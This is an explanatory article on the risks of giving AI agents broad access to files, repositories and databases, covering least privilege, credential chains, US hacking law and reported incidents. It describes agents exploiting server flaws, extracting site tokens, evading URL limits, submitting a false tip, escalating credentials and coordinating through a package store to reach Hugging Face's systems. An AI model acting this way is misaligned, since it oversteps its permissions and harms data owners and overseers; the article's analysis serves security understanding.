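# Unsanctioned AI access to files, repositories and databases, and the risks of granting broad access

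## What it means for an AI system to have access to data

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, which are programs that let it search a file store, read code, query a database or send a message. Its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, gives it a task in ordinary language, and the agent chooses the steps. A laboratory that develops AI or uses it for science may connect an agent to its whole file store, all its code repositories (each holding one project's code and the history of changes to it) and the commercial databases it subscribes to. The agent can then answer questions that require information from more than one folder.

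Such a grant gives the agent broad access, meaning access to much more than the current task needs. This creates a risk of unsanctioned access, in which the agent reads or uses data without the approval of its principal or of the data's owner, whether or not a technical barrier stood in the way. The agent may gain such access through steps it chooses itself, a password it comes across, or prompt injection, in which an outsider plants text that the agent takes as an instruction. The main remedy in computer security is least privilege, an old rule that a program or user should hold only the permissions its current job needs.

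### From the model to the file

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it can't open a file by itself. Software around the model gives it a list of tools and their descriptions, and when the model's output names a tool, that software runs it. Many products follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for how agents find and call tools. The tool sends a request to the system that holds the data, along with a password, key or token (a credential) that lets its holder use that system. The system checks what the credential allows, then returns the file or denies the request. A returned file goes into the agent's working context and normally stays there for the rest of the session.

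Nothing in this sequence checks why the agent needs the file. The file store only compares the credential with the operation and the file. An agent that opens the salary spreadsheet because someone asked for a salary forecast sends the same request as an agent that opens it while correcting a typo in a manual. This gap predates AI. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) points out that agents reach data through access controls that engineers designed for people and conventional services. Job descriptions and the tedium of opening files one at a time helped keep people from opening files they didn't need, even when the file store would have allowed it.

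Parkinson and colleagues also define three terms. A *permission* is an authorised operation on a resource, such as reading one folder. A *grant* is the decision that confers one or more permissions, and a single careless grant can confer millions. An agent's *effective authority* is everything it can cause to happen at a given moment, directly or through any credential or tool within its reach. This can extend far beyond the permissions an administrator wrote down. For example, if an agent has permission to read only one folder, but somebody has left the payroll database's password in a text file there, the agent's effective authority may include the payroll database.

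### Whose account the agent uses

An administrator can create an account for the agent and assign permissions to that account. The agent can instead use an employee's existing account.

Microsoft, which sells identity software, recommends giving each agent a separate account, with a named human owner and a written statement of the agent's purpose. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody’s watching how they use it* relays what the security company Nudge Security observed in its customers' systems. Some platforms give each agent its own account, but often the agent runs on its creator's API key (a secret string that identifies the caller) or on an OAuth grant, the standing permission that an employee creates by clicking "allow". If a sales manager builds an agent inside the company's customer database, the agent can reach whatever the manager can reach.

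An agent that borrows an employee's account gets broad access without anybody deciding that it should. The account covers everything the employee does, including current projects, finished projects and the shared folder from a committee that dissolved three years ago. The agent needs only a small part of this for one task but receives all of it. The access lasts until someone revokes it, often long after the employee has stopped using the tool. Nudge Security adds that an agent may keep its old access when its creator moves to a different job.

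When an agent uses an employee's account, its actions are also logged under that account, because a system logs the account whose credential it received. A reader of the log then can't easily separate what the employee did from what the agent did. Microsoft describes investigations that stall because the logs record which tool ran, but not who authorised the action or whether it fell within the agent's intended scope.

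Giving an agent a separate account lets the logs show which actions were its own, but doesn't by itself limit what it can access. Microsoft describes a team that gives its agent a general "Reader" role because that is quick, then adds broad write access so the agent can fix the problems it finds. The agent ends up with far too much authority, even though its actions are logged under its own name.

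### The GitHub token

Parkinson and colleagues examine a case on GitHub, the site where much of the world's software is stored and developed. A user connects a coding assistant to GitHub through GitHub's own MCP server and authenticates with a "classic" personal access token, a string used in place of a password. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, a token has its owner's capabilities, except those its scopes exclude. Parkinson and colleagues count about 40 tools available to the agent when the token has the "repo" scope. Of these, 16 can write, and all of them work on any repository the user can access.

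The user then asks for a summary of the open issues (bug reports and requests) in one repository. The agent needs only two tools, both read-only, and access to that repository. It doesn't need the other tools, about 38 of them, which include every tool that can change anything, or access to any other repository. Parkinson and colleagues counted the tools in a release from August 2026. The count will change as GitHub merges and adds tools, but the gap between what the agent can access and what it needs doesn't depend on the exact number.

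GitHub (2022) introduced a better-fitting credential, the "fine-grained" token. It has more than 50 separate permissions, each of which the user sets to no access, read, or read and write, and the user can confine it to chosen repositories. GitHub recommends these tokens wherever possible, but each one covers only resources belonging to a single owner, and they do not work for someone who contributes to an organisation's repository as an outside collaborator. A scientist on a project shared between institutes may well be in that position and would have to use the classic token.

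The list of tools an agent sees is a poor guide to what it can do, so anyone who wants to know has to look at its credential. GitHub (2026) explains that its server hides tools that a classic token's scopes don't cover, but shows every tool for a fine-grained token and relies on GitHub's API to reject calls the token doesn't permit. An agent with the narrower credential may therefore see more tools.

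Classic tokens can also last indefinitely, as GitHub wrote in 2022. GitHub now deletes those that nobody has used for a year and urges users to set an expiry date. But an agent that runs every Monday keeps its token in use, so a token without an expiry date can keep working for as long as the agent does. For long-lived connections, GitHub advises against personal tokens and recommends GitHub Apps, which give software an identity separate from any person's.

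### An invented laboratory

In a hypothetical laboratory, an AI agent can read 2,000,000 files, 600 code repositories and 5 commercial databases. A researcher asks it to summarize one project's results, which requires 40 files and one repository.

| Resource | The assistant can read | The summary needs | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 2,000,000 | 40 | 1,999,960 |
| Code repositories | 600 | 1 | 599 |
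| Commercial databases | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The task uses one in every 50,000 files the assistant could open, or 0.002%. If reading each file, repository and database counts as one permission, the assistant holds 2,000,605 permissions and needs 41. The laboratory could have granted all of them in three decisions, one for each kind of resource.

A count like this measures the breadth of access but is a poor indicator of potential harm, because every file counts equally. Most of the 1,999,960 surplus files might be raw instrument output that no outsider would want, but a few might be personnel records or results that a partner company supplied in confidence.

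### How common excess permission is

Parkinson and colleagues cite two figures to show that least privilege is rare in practice. Accounts used only 1% of their permissions in one vendor's analysis, and 99.8% of some 447,000 GitHub workflows were over-privileged. Both figures are real but narrower than they seem, and neither is about AI agents.

The 1% comes from Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023). Microsoft drew on more than 500 risk assessments across the large cloud platforms and counted "identities", which include human users as well as applications, scripts and virtual machines. It was selling a product for trimming excess permissions, which the report invites readers to try at the end. The denominator is also very large, because Microsoft counted over 40,000 permissions that an organisation could grant and classed more than half of the identities as super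 admins, who hold every one. A super admin would have to use 400 different permissions to reach even 1%. Over 60% of identities had used none of their permissions in 90 days, and Microsoft does not explain how it handled them in the average.

Other measurements are similar. Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* found that more than 90% of identities used less than 5% of their permissions, and its *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* put the share of permissions used at 2%, based on 209 million identities in its customers' clouds. Permiso, another cloud security company, reported 5.3% across all users and roles for 2022, according to Dark Reading's *Cloud Apps Still Demand Way More Privileges Than They Use*. These figures all come from vendors with a commercial interest in the problem, and customers who buy a permissions product may have unusually bad permissions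 problems. Even if the true figure were several times higher than any of these, though, most granted permissions would go unused. Some unused permissions are still necessary, such as those kept for emergencies.

The GitHub figure comes from a better source, *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022). Most of the researchers were at universities, and they had no permissions product to promote. They collected 447,238 workflows from 213,854 repositories. A workflow is an automated script that tests or publishes code when, for example, someone proposes a change. GitHub then gave every workflow write access to its repository unless the developer set different permissions, and only about 900 workflows (0.2%) set any. The other 99.8% were counted as over-privileged, so the figure measures how rarely developers change a default. The researchers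 did not check whether each workflow had a use for write access, and they argue on principle that systems of this kind should have no power to change code.

Later events support their reading. GitHub (2023) called the old default too permissive and switched it to read-only, but only for new enterprises, new personal repositories and new organisations outside any enterprise. Existing ones kept their settings, and a new organisation inside an existing enterprise inherited the enterprise's setting. Some months later, GitHub (2023) still found a significant number of workflows with full write access they didn't need. The 99.8% figure is therefore out of date for GitHub today, but it is still good evidence that a broad default persists until someone narrows it.

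The evidence on AI agents is newer and thinner. Among Nudge Security's customers with at least one agent, the median organisation had seven, and about 44% had more than ten. Help Net Security reports that agents often run on an employee's credentials, but gives no percentage. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) covers a survey by Syskit, a Microsoft 365 governance firm, of 327 IT and security decision-makers at American and British organisations with 500 or more employees. Only 43% had completed a thorough review of permissions before deploying AI tools on their data, 22% had a formal policy on what agents may access, and 9% let an agent inherit the full permissions of whoever deployed it.

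That 9% is hard to reconcile with Nudge Security's "often". The most likely explanation is that Syskit asked managers what their organisations allow, while Nudge Security looked at the connections employees had made. There is also some reason to doubt the answers Syskit received, since 83% of respondents said they knew exactly who could access sensitive data at any moment, but only 4% could have produced a complete access report for an auditor within an hour. The 9% is probably too low. None of these companies studied laboratories specifically, so any claim that laboratories are stricter or laxer than other organisations would be a guess.

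### Why laboratories grant broad access anyway

Over-privileging is partly due to carelessness. Dark Reading attributes it mostly to people wanting to avoid asking for more access later. But there is also a legitimate reason for it, which applies more strongly to agents.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares an agent with a phone app. An app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it, and an analyst can check the list against the code. An agent has no fixed purpose, because its job is whatever the user types next. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to comment on a particular issue in GitLab, a site similar to GitHub. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. Nobody could have written a policy allowing just those actions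 before the request arrived, and the policy has to change again when the user follows up by asking for a summary of the issue.

In a laboratory, even the request often doesn't show which files the assistant needs. The researcher who wants one project's results summarised does not know which 40 files hold them. Some may be in the project folder, and others in a former colleague's folder or in a directory that an instrument fills automatically with names like "run_0417". Finding them is a large part of what the researcher wants done. An administrator who had to name the 40 files in advance would have to do that work first. If the administrator granted access to too few files, the summary would be incomplete, possibly without anyone noticing. Christodorescu and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between wider access for better performance and tighter access for safety, and treat it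 as an open research problem.

The argument is sound, but it justifies less access than assistants are usually granted. It supports letting the assistant search widely while it works on the summary, but not leaving all 2,000,000 files open afterward or including the five commercial databases, which the assistant doesn't need to summarize the laboratory's own results.

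## When access counts as unsanctioned

The researcher in the invented laboratory approved a summary. It is harder to say whether that approval covers every file the assistant opens on the way. A partner company whose confidential results are in one of those files may not answer as the researcher would. Arguments about whether an agent was "allowed" to read something tend to mix up four questions:

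- Could the agent reach the data?
- Did the system permit the request?
- Did the principal intend the access?
- Did the owner of the data agree to it?

An agent can reach anything within its effective authority, including data it could get by exploiting a software flaw or using somebody else's password. A system permits a request when its access rules, working as intended, approve it. The owner is whoever has the right to decide who uses the data. That may be the laboratory, a partner company or the publisher of a commercial database. A publisher's licence might let scientists run searches but forbid software from copying the results in bulk.

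Intention is hard to judge because the agent chooses the steps, and the principal has almost never considered a particular file access beforehand. A workable test is whether the principal would have said yes if the agent had stopped to ask. The test is weak when applied afterward, because a principal who already has a useful result may approve access they would have refused in advance.

### Cases where the answers differ

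An agent can reach things that the system's rules don't permit it to access. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) lists four kinds of behaviour by the company's Claude models, one of which is exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes how Claude Mythos Preview did this. After getting an error message from a university's public analysis tool, the model found a script on the university's server that returned any file a visitor requested, including the script's own code. That code contained an injection flaw, a place where the server would run a visitor's text as a command. The model used the flaw to finish its calculations, although the university had not permitted the tool's public users to run commands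 on its server.

A system can also permit more access than the principal intended. Suppose a coding assistant needs one token to run a test, and the token is in a configuration file with 30 other secrets. The assistant reads the whole file, which the file store allows because it can't restrict access to individual lines. The user presumably wanted the assistant to have only the one token, but the other 30 secrets are now in its working context too.

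Suppose a company blocks the connection between its document store and an AI tool, and an employee gets round the block by creating a new token and pasting it into the tool. The employee, who is the agent's principal, intends the access, and the document store accepts the token, but the company, as the owner, has clearly refused. The employee is at fault, and the agent may not know the block exists. Checking with the employee wouldn't help, because the employee would say yes.

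Access can also be unsanctioned when the owner of the data has no objection but the principal does. Anthropic limits the length of the web addresses that some of its fetch tools accept, partly to protect against injection attacks. Search Engine Journal reports that several models, including Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5, used free URL shorteners to get around the limit. The owner of a public web page presumably doesn't care how long an address its visitors use, but Anthropic, which set the limit, did.

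The four questions are hard to apply to an incident at Meta in March 2026, in which an agent gave advice and people who followed it opened data to colleagues. An administrator who reviewed only the agent's own permissions would have missed the problem, because people changed the access and other people gained it. The questions have to be asked about the colleagues instead. They could reach the data and the system permitted it, but only because somebody had changed a setting on bad advice, so the system's permission did not mean the company had agreed.

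### Tokens that any visitor can get

Another of Anthropic's four categories covers cases where Claude bypassed a restriction and reached data behind "a token or a fee". Two of these cases are hard to classify because in both, the website itself hands out the token.

Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes one case in which Claude Mythos 5 had to identify the place shown in a photo. The model turned to a local government's property map to narrow down its guesses, but it couldn't click through web pages as a person would. When anyone opens the map, the site sends their browser a settings file containing access tokens. Claude took working tokens from that file and queried the map's server directly.

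The server accepted the tokens, so in a narrow sense the system permitted the queries, but it is less clear whether the owner agreed to them. The local government gave those tokens to every visitor's browser so that people could look at a map. A program with the token might be able to copy a large part of the records behind the map, and an owner who is content for people to look up a few properties at a time could object to that. There is no sign that Claude copied anything on that scale. Search Engine Journal writes that the map data was also available only for a fee, but Anthropic's wording, "a token or a fee", is consistent with a map that was free to view.

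The other case, which became a political story, involved an Anthropic researcher who was using Mythos 5 to collect public aggregate vote counts from Georgia for a statistics project. According to Outlook India's *Claude AI, Georgia Voter Data and the 2026 US Midterms Paywall Dispute* (2026), the model found from an archived copy of a state agency's website that the agency's dashboard issued access tokens. It requested one without being told to, then queried the dashboard. Both Anthropic and the state say that Claude did not access individual voter records or the registration system.

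Anthropic and the Georgia Secretary of State's office have given different accounts of whether the state vote count data that Claude accessed cost money. The Business Times' *Anthropic's Claude accessed Georgia state vote count data behind paywall* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in a statement on 25 October that Claude had bypassed a paywall. Anthropic's spokesperson also told the news site Axios that the information was "normally available for a fee". A day later, the Secretary of State's office said Anthropic had confirmed that the agent had not bypassed a paywall and that the information came from the state's free public Data Hub.

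State officials had good reason to play down the incident because an election was eight days away. Anthropic's first account is more credible because the company was admitting something against its own interest, but it may have misunderstood how the state sells its data. Both sides could be partly right if Georgia charges for a file of the same figures that it displays for free, but neither has said that it does.

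The case is more serious if Georgia normally charged a fee, because Claude then skipped a condition the owner had set. If the data was free, the owner had already agreed to let anyone have it, and the remaining complaint is about how Claude got it. Jordan Fuchs, the deputy secretary of state, called it "publicly available data accessed through our data hub", which suggests the state doesn't mind. The researcher may not have minded either. Anthropic still counted the action as unintended and says it has added measures to block similar ones. That seems right even on Georgia's account, because Claude requested the token without knowing the state wouldn't mind.

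The federal government was more concerned. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* quotes a White House statement about the "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems". The statement came out on the same day as Anthropic's report and dealt with all the incidents together, so it doesn't show whether using a token that any visitor can get is unauthorised.

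### Forms and agreements

Some of the actions in the report went beyond reading. Anthropic had assigned Claude Haiku 4.5 to perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. The model submitted a tip claiming that the sender recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information, as Search Engine Journal reports, but did not mention submitting forms. Nobody at Anthropic would have approved a false homicide tip if asked, but the people who wrote the instructions had listed only the bad outcomes they could think of.

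In another test, Haiku 4.5 had an explicit instruction to stop before the final submission. It submitted several times anyway because it wrongly expected one more confirmation page.

Many databases require visitors to accept a data-use agreement before downloading records. These agreements typically ask visitors to promise something, such as not to share the records or try to identify the people in them. If an agent accepts the agreement on its user's behalf, the system permits the download and the owner appears to have agreed. But the owner agreed in return for a promise, and the user who is supposed to keep it has never seen it. A scientist could unknowingly break the terms a month later by emailing the file to a collaborator. The approval is therefore defective on both sides, although in a log it would look like an ordinary visitor ticking a box.

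### "What the system allows is allowed"

There is a simple view on which most of these cases are no problem at all. Programmers often take it for granted about public websites, and it is better than its critics tend to admit. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. An owner who wants to keep agents away from some data can put a barrier in front of it.
2. If there is no barrier, or the barrier opens, the owner has agreed to the access.
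3. An agent may do anything the owner has agreed to, unless its principal has forbidden it.
4. Therefore any access that the system allows, and the principal hasn't forbidden, is sanctioned.

A large company with a security team can put up barriers to unwanted access, but this is harder for an owner whose only options are crude. The property map has to send a token to every browser to load, so a barrier that stopped Claude might also have stopped the public. In a laboratory, an administrator may find that the only credential that works for an outside collaborator is GitHub's classic token, which gives access to far more than one project. When an owner has to choose between two bad settings, we can infer little from the choice about what the owner wants.

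The weakest step is inferring that the owner agreed to access because a barrier was open. A barrier can be open by mistake, and people don't agree to things they know nothing about. The university did not agree to let strangers run commands when it failed to notice a flaw in its script, and somebody who publishes a password by accident has not agreed to let others use it.

Still, people rely on the same inference whenever they use the web. They don't ask a website's owner for permission before reading a page, and search engines would be impossible if they had to. When an owner knowingly builds a system to answer strangers, its answer is decent evidence that the owner agrees to the access. Georgia's dashboard looks like a system of this kind. The inference therefore depends on whether the owner knew about the opening, which an agent can sometimes tell. For example, a token that a page issues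 to every visitor is some evidence that the owner chose to allow access, while a password in an old configuration file almost certainly isn't.

The Philadelphia tip is a good reason not to treat a principal's silence as permission. Treating silence as refusal isn't workable either, because an agent gets its instructions in a sentence or two and would have to stop at nearly every step. As a compromise, the agent could treat silence as permission to read what an owner has plainly published, and as refusal when the next step is to sign something, submit something or use a credential that nobody gave it. Under that rule, Claude would have had to ask before using the map's tokens, which seems worth the risk of annoying the person running the test.

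Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to persistence. When a restriction blocks the assigned task, Claude tends to look for a way past it when it should stop. If an agent has to work around an obstacle, it was often put there on purpose, and the existence of a workaround doesn't change that intent. The obstacle is weaker evidence of intent when it is just a limitation of the agent's own tools, like Claude's inability to click on the map.

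### The law and the "gates"

American law has partly adopted the simple view, for one purpose. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by "exceed[ing] authorized access". The Supreme Court interpreted the second phrase in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, took money to look up a licence plate in a law-enforcement database. He had a valid password and was allowed to use the database for police work, but his department's policy forbade him to use it for anything else.

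The Court decided by six votes to three that Van Buren had not broken this law. Justice Barrett's majority opinion describes a "gates-up-or-down" test, under which a person either can or can't access a computer, or a certain area within it. If they can, doing so for a bad purpose isn't a crime under this law. The majority worried that the government's reading would make criminals of ordinary employees who send a personal email from a work computer against company policy. Justice Thomas, in dissent, thought that permission is normally given for a particular purpose, and compared Van Buren to a valet who may park a customer's car but may not take it for a joyride.

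Under the ruling, much of what an agent with broad access inside a laboratory can open counts as authorised. If its account can open the salary spreadsheet, opening it is authorised under this statute, even if the agent only had to correct a typo. But the Court decided only what counts as one federal crime. It did not find that Van Buren had behaved acceptably, and the decision does not stop a laboratory from disciplining an employee, or a publisher from suing over a breached licence.

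In a footnote, the Court declined to decide whether the gates are only technical or whether a contract or written policy can also lower one. The blocked-connection example depends on that question. The employee's new token works, so the technical gate is up, but the company has said that this tool may not connect. *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022) offers some further guidance on public websites. hiQ had copied public profiles from LinkedIn, and a federal appeals court reasoned that a site open to everyone has no gates, so visiting it probably can't be "without authorization". That reasoning would help anyone defending the Georgia access, if the state is right that the data was free. It would help less with the map, whose server did check for a token, and not at all with the university's server. hiQ still lost in part, because the trial court later found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement.

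*Van Buren* also leaves open how the statute applies when software gains the access. The statute punishes whoever "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorization, and it was written for people and organisations. Van Buren knew what he was looking up and why. In the Georgia case, the researcher wanted statistics and didn't ask for a token, and the model that requested the token can't be a defendant. A prosecutor would have to show that a person had the intent, perhaps someone at the developer who knew that the agent tended to do such things and ran it anyway. But knowing that something might happen normally falls short of intending it, and the Court didn't need to consider this question.

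It is harder to judge whether access is unsanctioned when an agent's reasoning contains a mistake that would matter if a person had made it. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* describes a January 2026 incident in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a security exercise that should have had no internet connection. The model accidentally broke its intended target and tried eight times to quit the task, but couldn't. It then came across a real organisation's machine, found a password in a file, used it to gain administrator access and viewed one person's personal information. In its reasoning, it considered that the machine might belong to an uninvolved third party only 1% of the time. When Anthropic questioned the model afterwards, it answered 79% of the time that the target had been built for the exercise, and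 otherwise that the machine was real but still part of the exercise.

A human tester who honestly believed this could fairly argue that they did not intend unauthorised access. It is unclear whether the model's answers support the same argument. The model gave them afterwards, in reply to questions, and a model's explanation of its conduct may not match what caused it. Even if the answers show a sincere mistake, that is a poor excuse for the company that left the exercise connected to the internet.

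Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and the founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, told SC Media that once a victim files a criminal complaint, a prosecutor must investigate and, if an offence is plausible, must indict. That overstates the duty of prosecutors in the United States, who have wide discretion about whom to charge, though it is closer to the rule in some other countries. A civil negligence claim looks easier for an injured owner, because it would depend on whether the developer took reasonable care and wouldn't require proof of intent.

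### Owners who granted nothing

In mid-October 2026 India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, issued an advisory about AI agents entering systems whose owners, unlike most of those discussed so far, had neither opened anything to the public nor given anyone an account. Mint's *CERT-In issues critical alert after autonomous AI agents access live systems* (2026) reports that several AI developers had told the agency their agents had gone beyond their assigned tasks during research and evaluation and reached the live systems of Indian organisations. The agents read business records containing personal data and confidential material. They got in with credentials and connection settings that the organisations had left exposed in application configurations, public code repositories and overly permissive cloud roles.

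Probably none of the affected organisations had noticed the access. They learned of it only because the AI developers reviewed their own records and disclosed it. Aryan (2026), in *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls*, writes that "most" of the companies were unaware, but Mint reports that all of them were, as does ETV Bharat's *CERT-In Warns of AI Agents Accessing Indian Firms' Systems, Confidential Data* (2026), which stays closer to the advisory's wording.

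Organisations may detect some agents without the advisory showing it. Its group consists of incidents that developers reported, so an organisation that spotted an agent and quietly shut it out might never have been counted. CERT-In also doesn't name the organisations or say how many there were. Still, there is good reason to expect poor detection. Rajesh Chhabra of the security firm Acronis told Aryan that access through an exposed credential or an unnecessary permission sets off no alarms. He sells security products, but he is right that a system that checks only the credential will record a normal visit.

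The four questions get mixed answers for these owners. The agents could reach the data, and the systems permitted the requests in the sense that the credentials were genuine. But the developers say the agents exceeded their assigned tasks, so the principals didn't intend the access. Nobody had asked the owners, who could not object to access they didn't know about, and the simple view would wrongly count their silence as agreement. The owners had been careless with their passwords, and CERT-In says conventional security lapses lay behind all the incidents. That carelessness explains how an agent got in, but it doesn't make the access sanctioned.

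Owners can narrow access they knowingly granted, or revoke it when the project ends, but if they never granted it, they have to find the exposed credentials instead. CERT-In tells organisations to search their code, including its history, for passwords and keys, to replace any they find, and to keep logs for at least 180 days. Keeping logs that long matters because an incident can be discovered long after it happens. In Philadelphia the false tip came in on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September. The police had flagged it as spam, so it did little damage, but the department still called the two-month delay "unacceptable". After a delay that long, a laboratory that deletes its logs after 30 days could not check what an agent had read.

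These owners also depend on the developer deciding to look for incidents. Anthropic began going through its transcripts in July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, and the disclosures to CERT-In were voluntary. Ghaffary reports that American officials said on the day of Anthropic's report that they now required AI companies to notify affected parties. This requirement helps only if the developer finds the incident. CERT-In therefore asks developers and research laboratories to block all outbound connections that a task doesn't strictly need, and to enforce this in the network instead of relying on instructions to the model. In the incidents that developers disclosed, agents also recovered the same exposed credential more than once and reused it in separate operations. Other agents that find the credential can get in the same way until the owner replaces it.

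## How one permission leads to others

Many of the credentials in CERT-In's advisory were in configuration files and public code. Like the payroll password in the first section, such credentials give an agent access that its permission list does not show. One password can also open a system that holds the password to another system.

### Following every credential

Effective authority can be defined precisely enough to count. Start with everything the agent has permission to use. Add every system that a credential somewhere in that set opens, look through the additions for more credentials, and repeat until a round adds nothing. If A₀ is the set of resources the agent was granted, and K(A) is everything that the credentials in a set A open, each round is:

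Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ ∪ K(Aₙ)

The agent's effective authority is the set at which this stops growing. Software flaws can extend it further.

Suppose the invented laboratory has a second, more modest agent that can read one project folder.

1. The agent's permission list contains 200 files and nothing else.
2. One of the files is an old script with a key in it, and the key opens 30 code repositories. The agent can now reach 230 resources.
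3. One of the 30 repositories contains the password to a database of tissue donors. That makes 231, and the database holds no further credentials, so the search ends.

An administrator would say this agent has access to 200 project files. Nearly all the harm it could do would come from its access to the donor database, the resource farthest from anything the administrator approved.

Trimming the list doesn't reduce the agent's reach in proportion. If the administrator halves the folder to 100 files without knowing about the key, there is an even chance that the script remains, in which case the agent can still reach all 30 repositories and the database. Cancelling the key would cut off those 31 resources and leave the agent all its files. Deleting the key from the script would be less effective, because copies may survive in backups or in the working context of an agent that has already read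 it.

Some links need two credentials. The donor database might accept its password only from inside the laboratory's network, which requires a separate key. An agent with only one of these credentials can't get in, but two agents that each hold one can get in together if they can leave notes for each other. An administrator therefore has to count the access of such agents as one set.

### Can anyone compute where the links lead?

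The search in the example is easy because nothing changes while it runs. Real systems let users and programs change who can access what, for example by sharing a folder or creating an account. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved that no single procedure can determine, for every such system, whether someone could eventually gain a given right they don't have.

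The model is a table called an access matrix. It has a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the rights that the subject has to the object. Rules called commands change the table. A command first checks that certain cells contain certain rights, then makes a fixed list of changes. Each change adds or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. For example, the command for sharing a file checks that the person sharing it owns it, then adds "read" to the recipient's cell for that file. The table is "safe" for a right if no sequence of commands, however long, can add that right to a cell that lacked it.

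The proof uses the table to simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Harrison and his co-authors represent each square of the tape with a subject and each symbol with a right, then write commands that copy the machine's moves. A particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. A procedure that always predicted leaks would therefore also predict, for every Turing machine, whether it ever reaches its final state, which was already known to be impossible.

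The result assumes that the rules can be anything expressible in the model, that a command can make several changes at once, and that there is no limit on creating new subjects. Dropping some of these assumptions changes the answer. If every command makes only one change, a procedure exists, though Harrison and colleagues admit that such systems aren't realistic. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found an error in the proof of how hard this restricted case is, but the error doesn't affect the argument from Turing machines. If nothing new can be created, a procedure also exists, but it would probably take exponential time, which is too slow for a large organisation.

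The theorem shows that no single method can determine what an agent can reach in every system, but Harrison and colleagues stress that one can still prove a particular system safe. They also suggest removing trusted people from the table before testing, because an owner can always give a right away, and the test would otherwise fail for that trivial reason. The administrator then has to decide whom to trust, and would probably have trusted the employee in the previous section who pasted a new token into a blocked tool.

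The take-grant model gets a quick answer by fixing the rules in advance. Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, gave a test whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the system. Bishop, in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, describes the system as a graph, with arrows for rights and four rules for changing them:

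- **Take:** a subject with the "take" right over something can acquire any right that thing holds.
- **Grant:** a subject with the "grant" right over something can give it any right the subject holds.
- **Create:** a subject can make a new subject or object and give itself rights over it.
- **Remove:** a subject can give up its own rights.

Under these rules, a right can spread only along chains of take and grant arrows. The test checks for a suitable chain from someone who holds the right to someone who wants it, with subjects at the points where somebody has to act. It works even if the subjects can create new things without limit. The basic version assumes that everyone along the chain cooperates. A second, equally fast version, which Bishop calls theft, checks whether the right can spread even if none of its original holders gives it away. This is closer to the situation of an owner who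 never consented.

The trade-off for this speed is that the model can't express rules like "you may pass on permission to read but not permission to write", which many organisations have. The model also treats authority and information separately. In Bishop's example, a user who is shown a document they have no authority to read gains information but no new right. Passwords break this separation because anyone who learns one can use it. To apply the model to an agent, an administrator would have to draw a "take" arrow to every readable file that contains a working credential.

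I think the real obstacle for a laboratory is drawing the graph, which has little to do with undecidability. A computer can search the finished graph in moments, but drawing it requires knowing which of 2,000,000 files contain a working password and what each password opens.

Neither result covers faulty software. Bishop distinguishes a "safe" model, whose rules never let a right leak, from a "secure" system, which also carries out those rules correctly. The agents in the next case used both leaked credentials and software flaws.

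### The package store

Between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing moved from a software package store into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report with times for most of the steps.

The agents worked in closed environments, many without internet access. They still needed to install software, so OpenAI ran an internal package store, using a product called Artifactory, and gave them a shared credential for it. The credential also let them write files to the store, so agents working on unrelated tasks could leave messages for one another. On a permission list, this access would have looked harmless because the store existed to let agents fetch packages.

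On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using Google Drive documents it couldn't reach. OpenAI hadn't meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the package store, but left a file behind. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file it couldn't reach for its task. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, and left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

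On 13 May another agent from the same experiment needed the same protein file. It had controlled internet access, and after several searches failed, it looked for the file on Hugging Face using a user's token that was already exposed online. Meanwhile, other agents found the notes in the store and added their own, turning it into a message board. The shared credential was enough for all of this, so the agents didn't need a software flaw.

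By 26 May, with some help from the message board, agents had found a flaw in the store that let them reach the internet through it. A month later, agents in a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym used another flaw to turn the shared credential into an administrator's credential. An internal OpenAI team had noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May, and on 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert that responders traced to ExploitGym. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity made the store unavailable. OpenAI rebuilt it, withdrew the shared credential and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

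### From the store to Hugging Face

The agents got back on the internet the next day through a flaw unrelated to the shared credential, so they did not use the credential to reach Hugging Face. The credential contributed less directly. The model behind most of the July activity had been in training while the message board and the earlier route to the internet existed, and its agents soon rebuilt the board.

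Agents in several tests inferred that Hugging Face might host material related to their tasks, and went looking for answers there.

| July | What the agents already had | What it opened | Why it was open |
|---|---|---|---|
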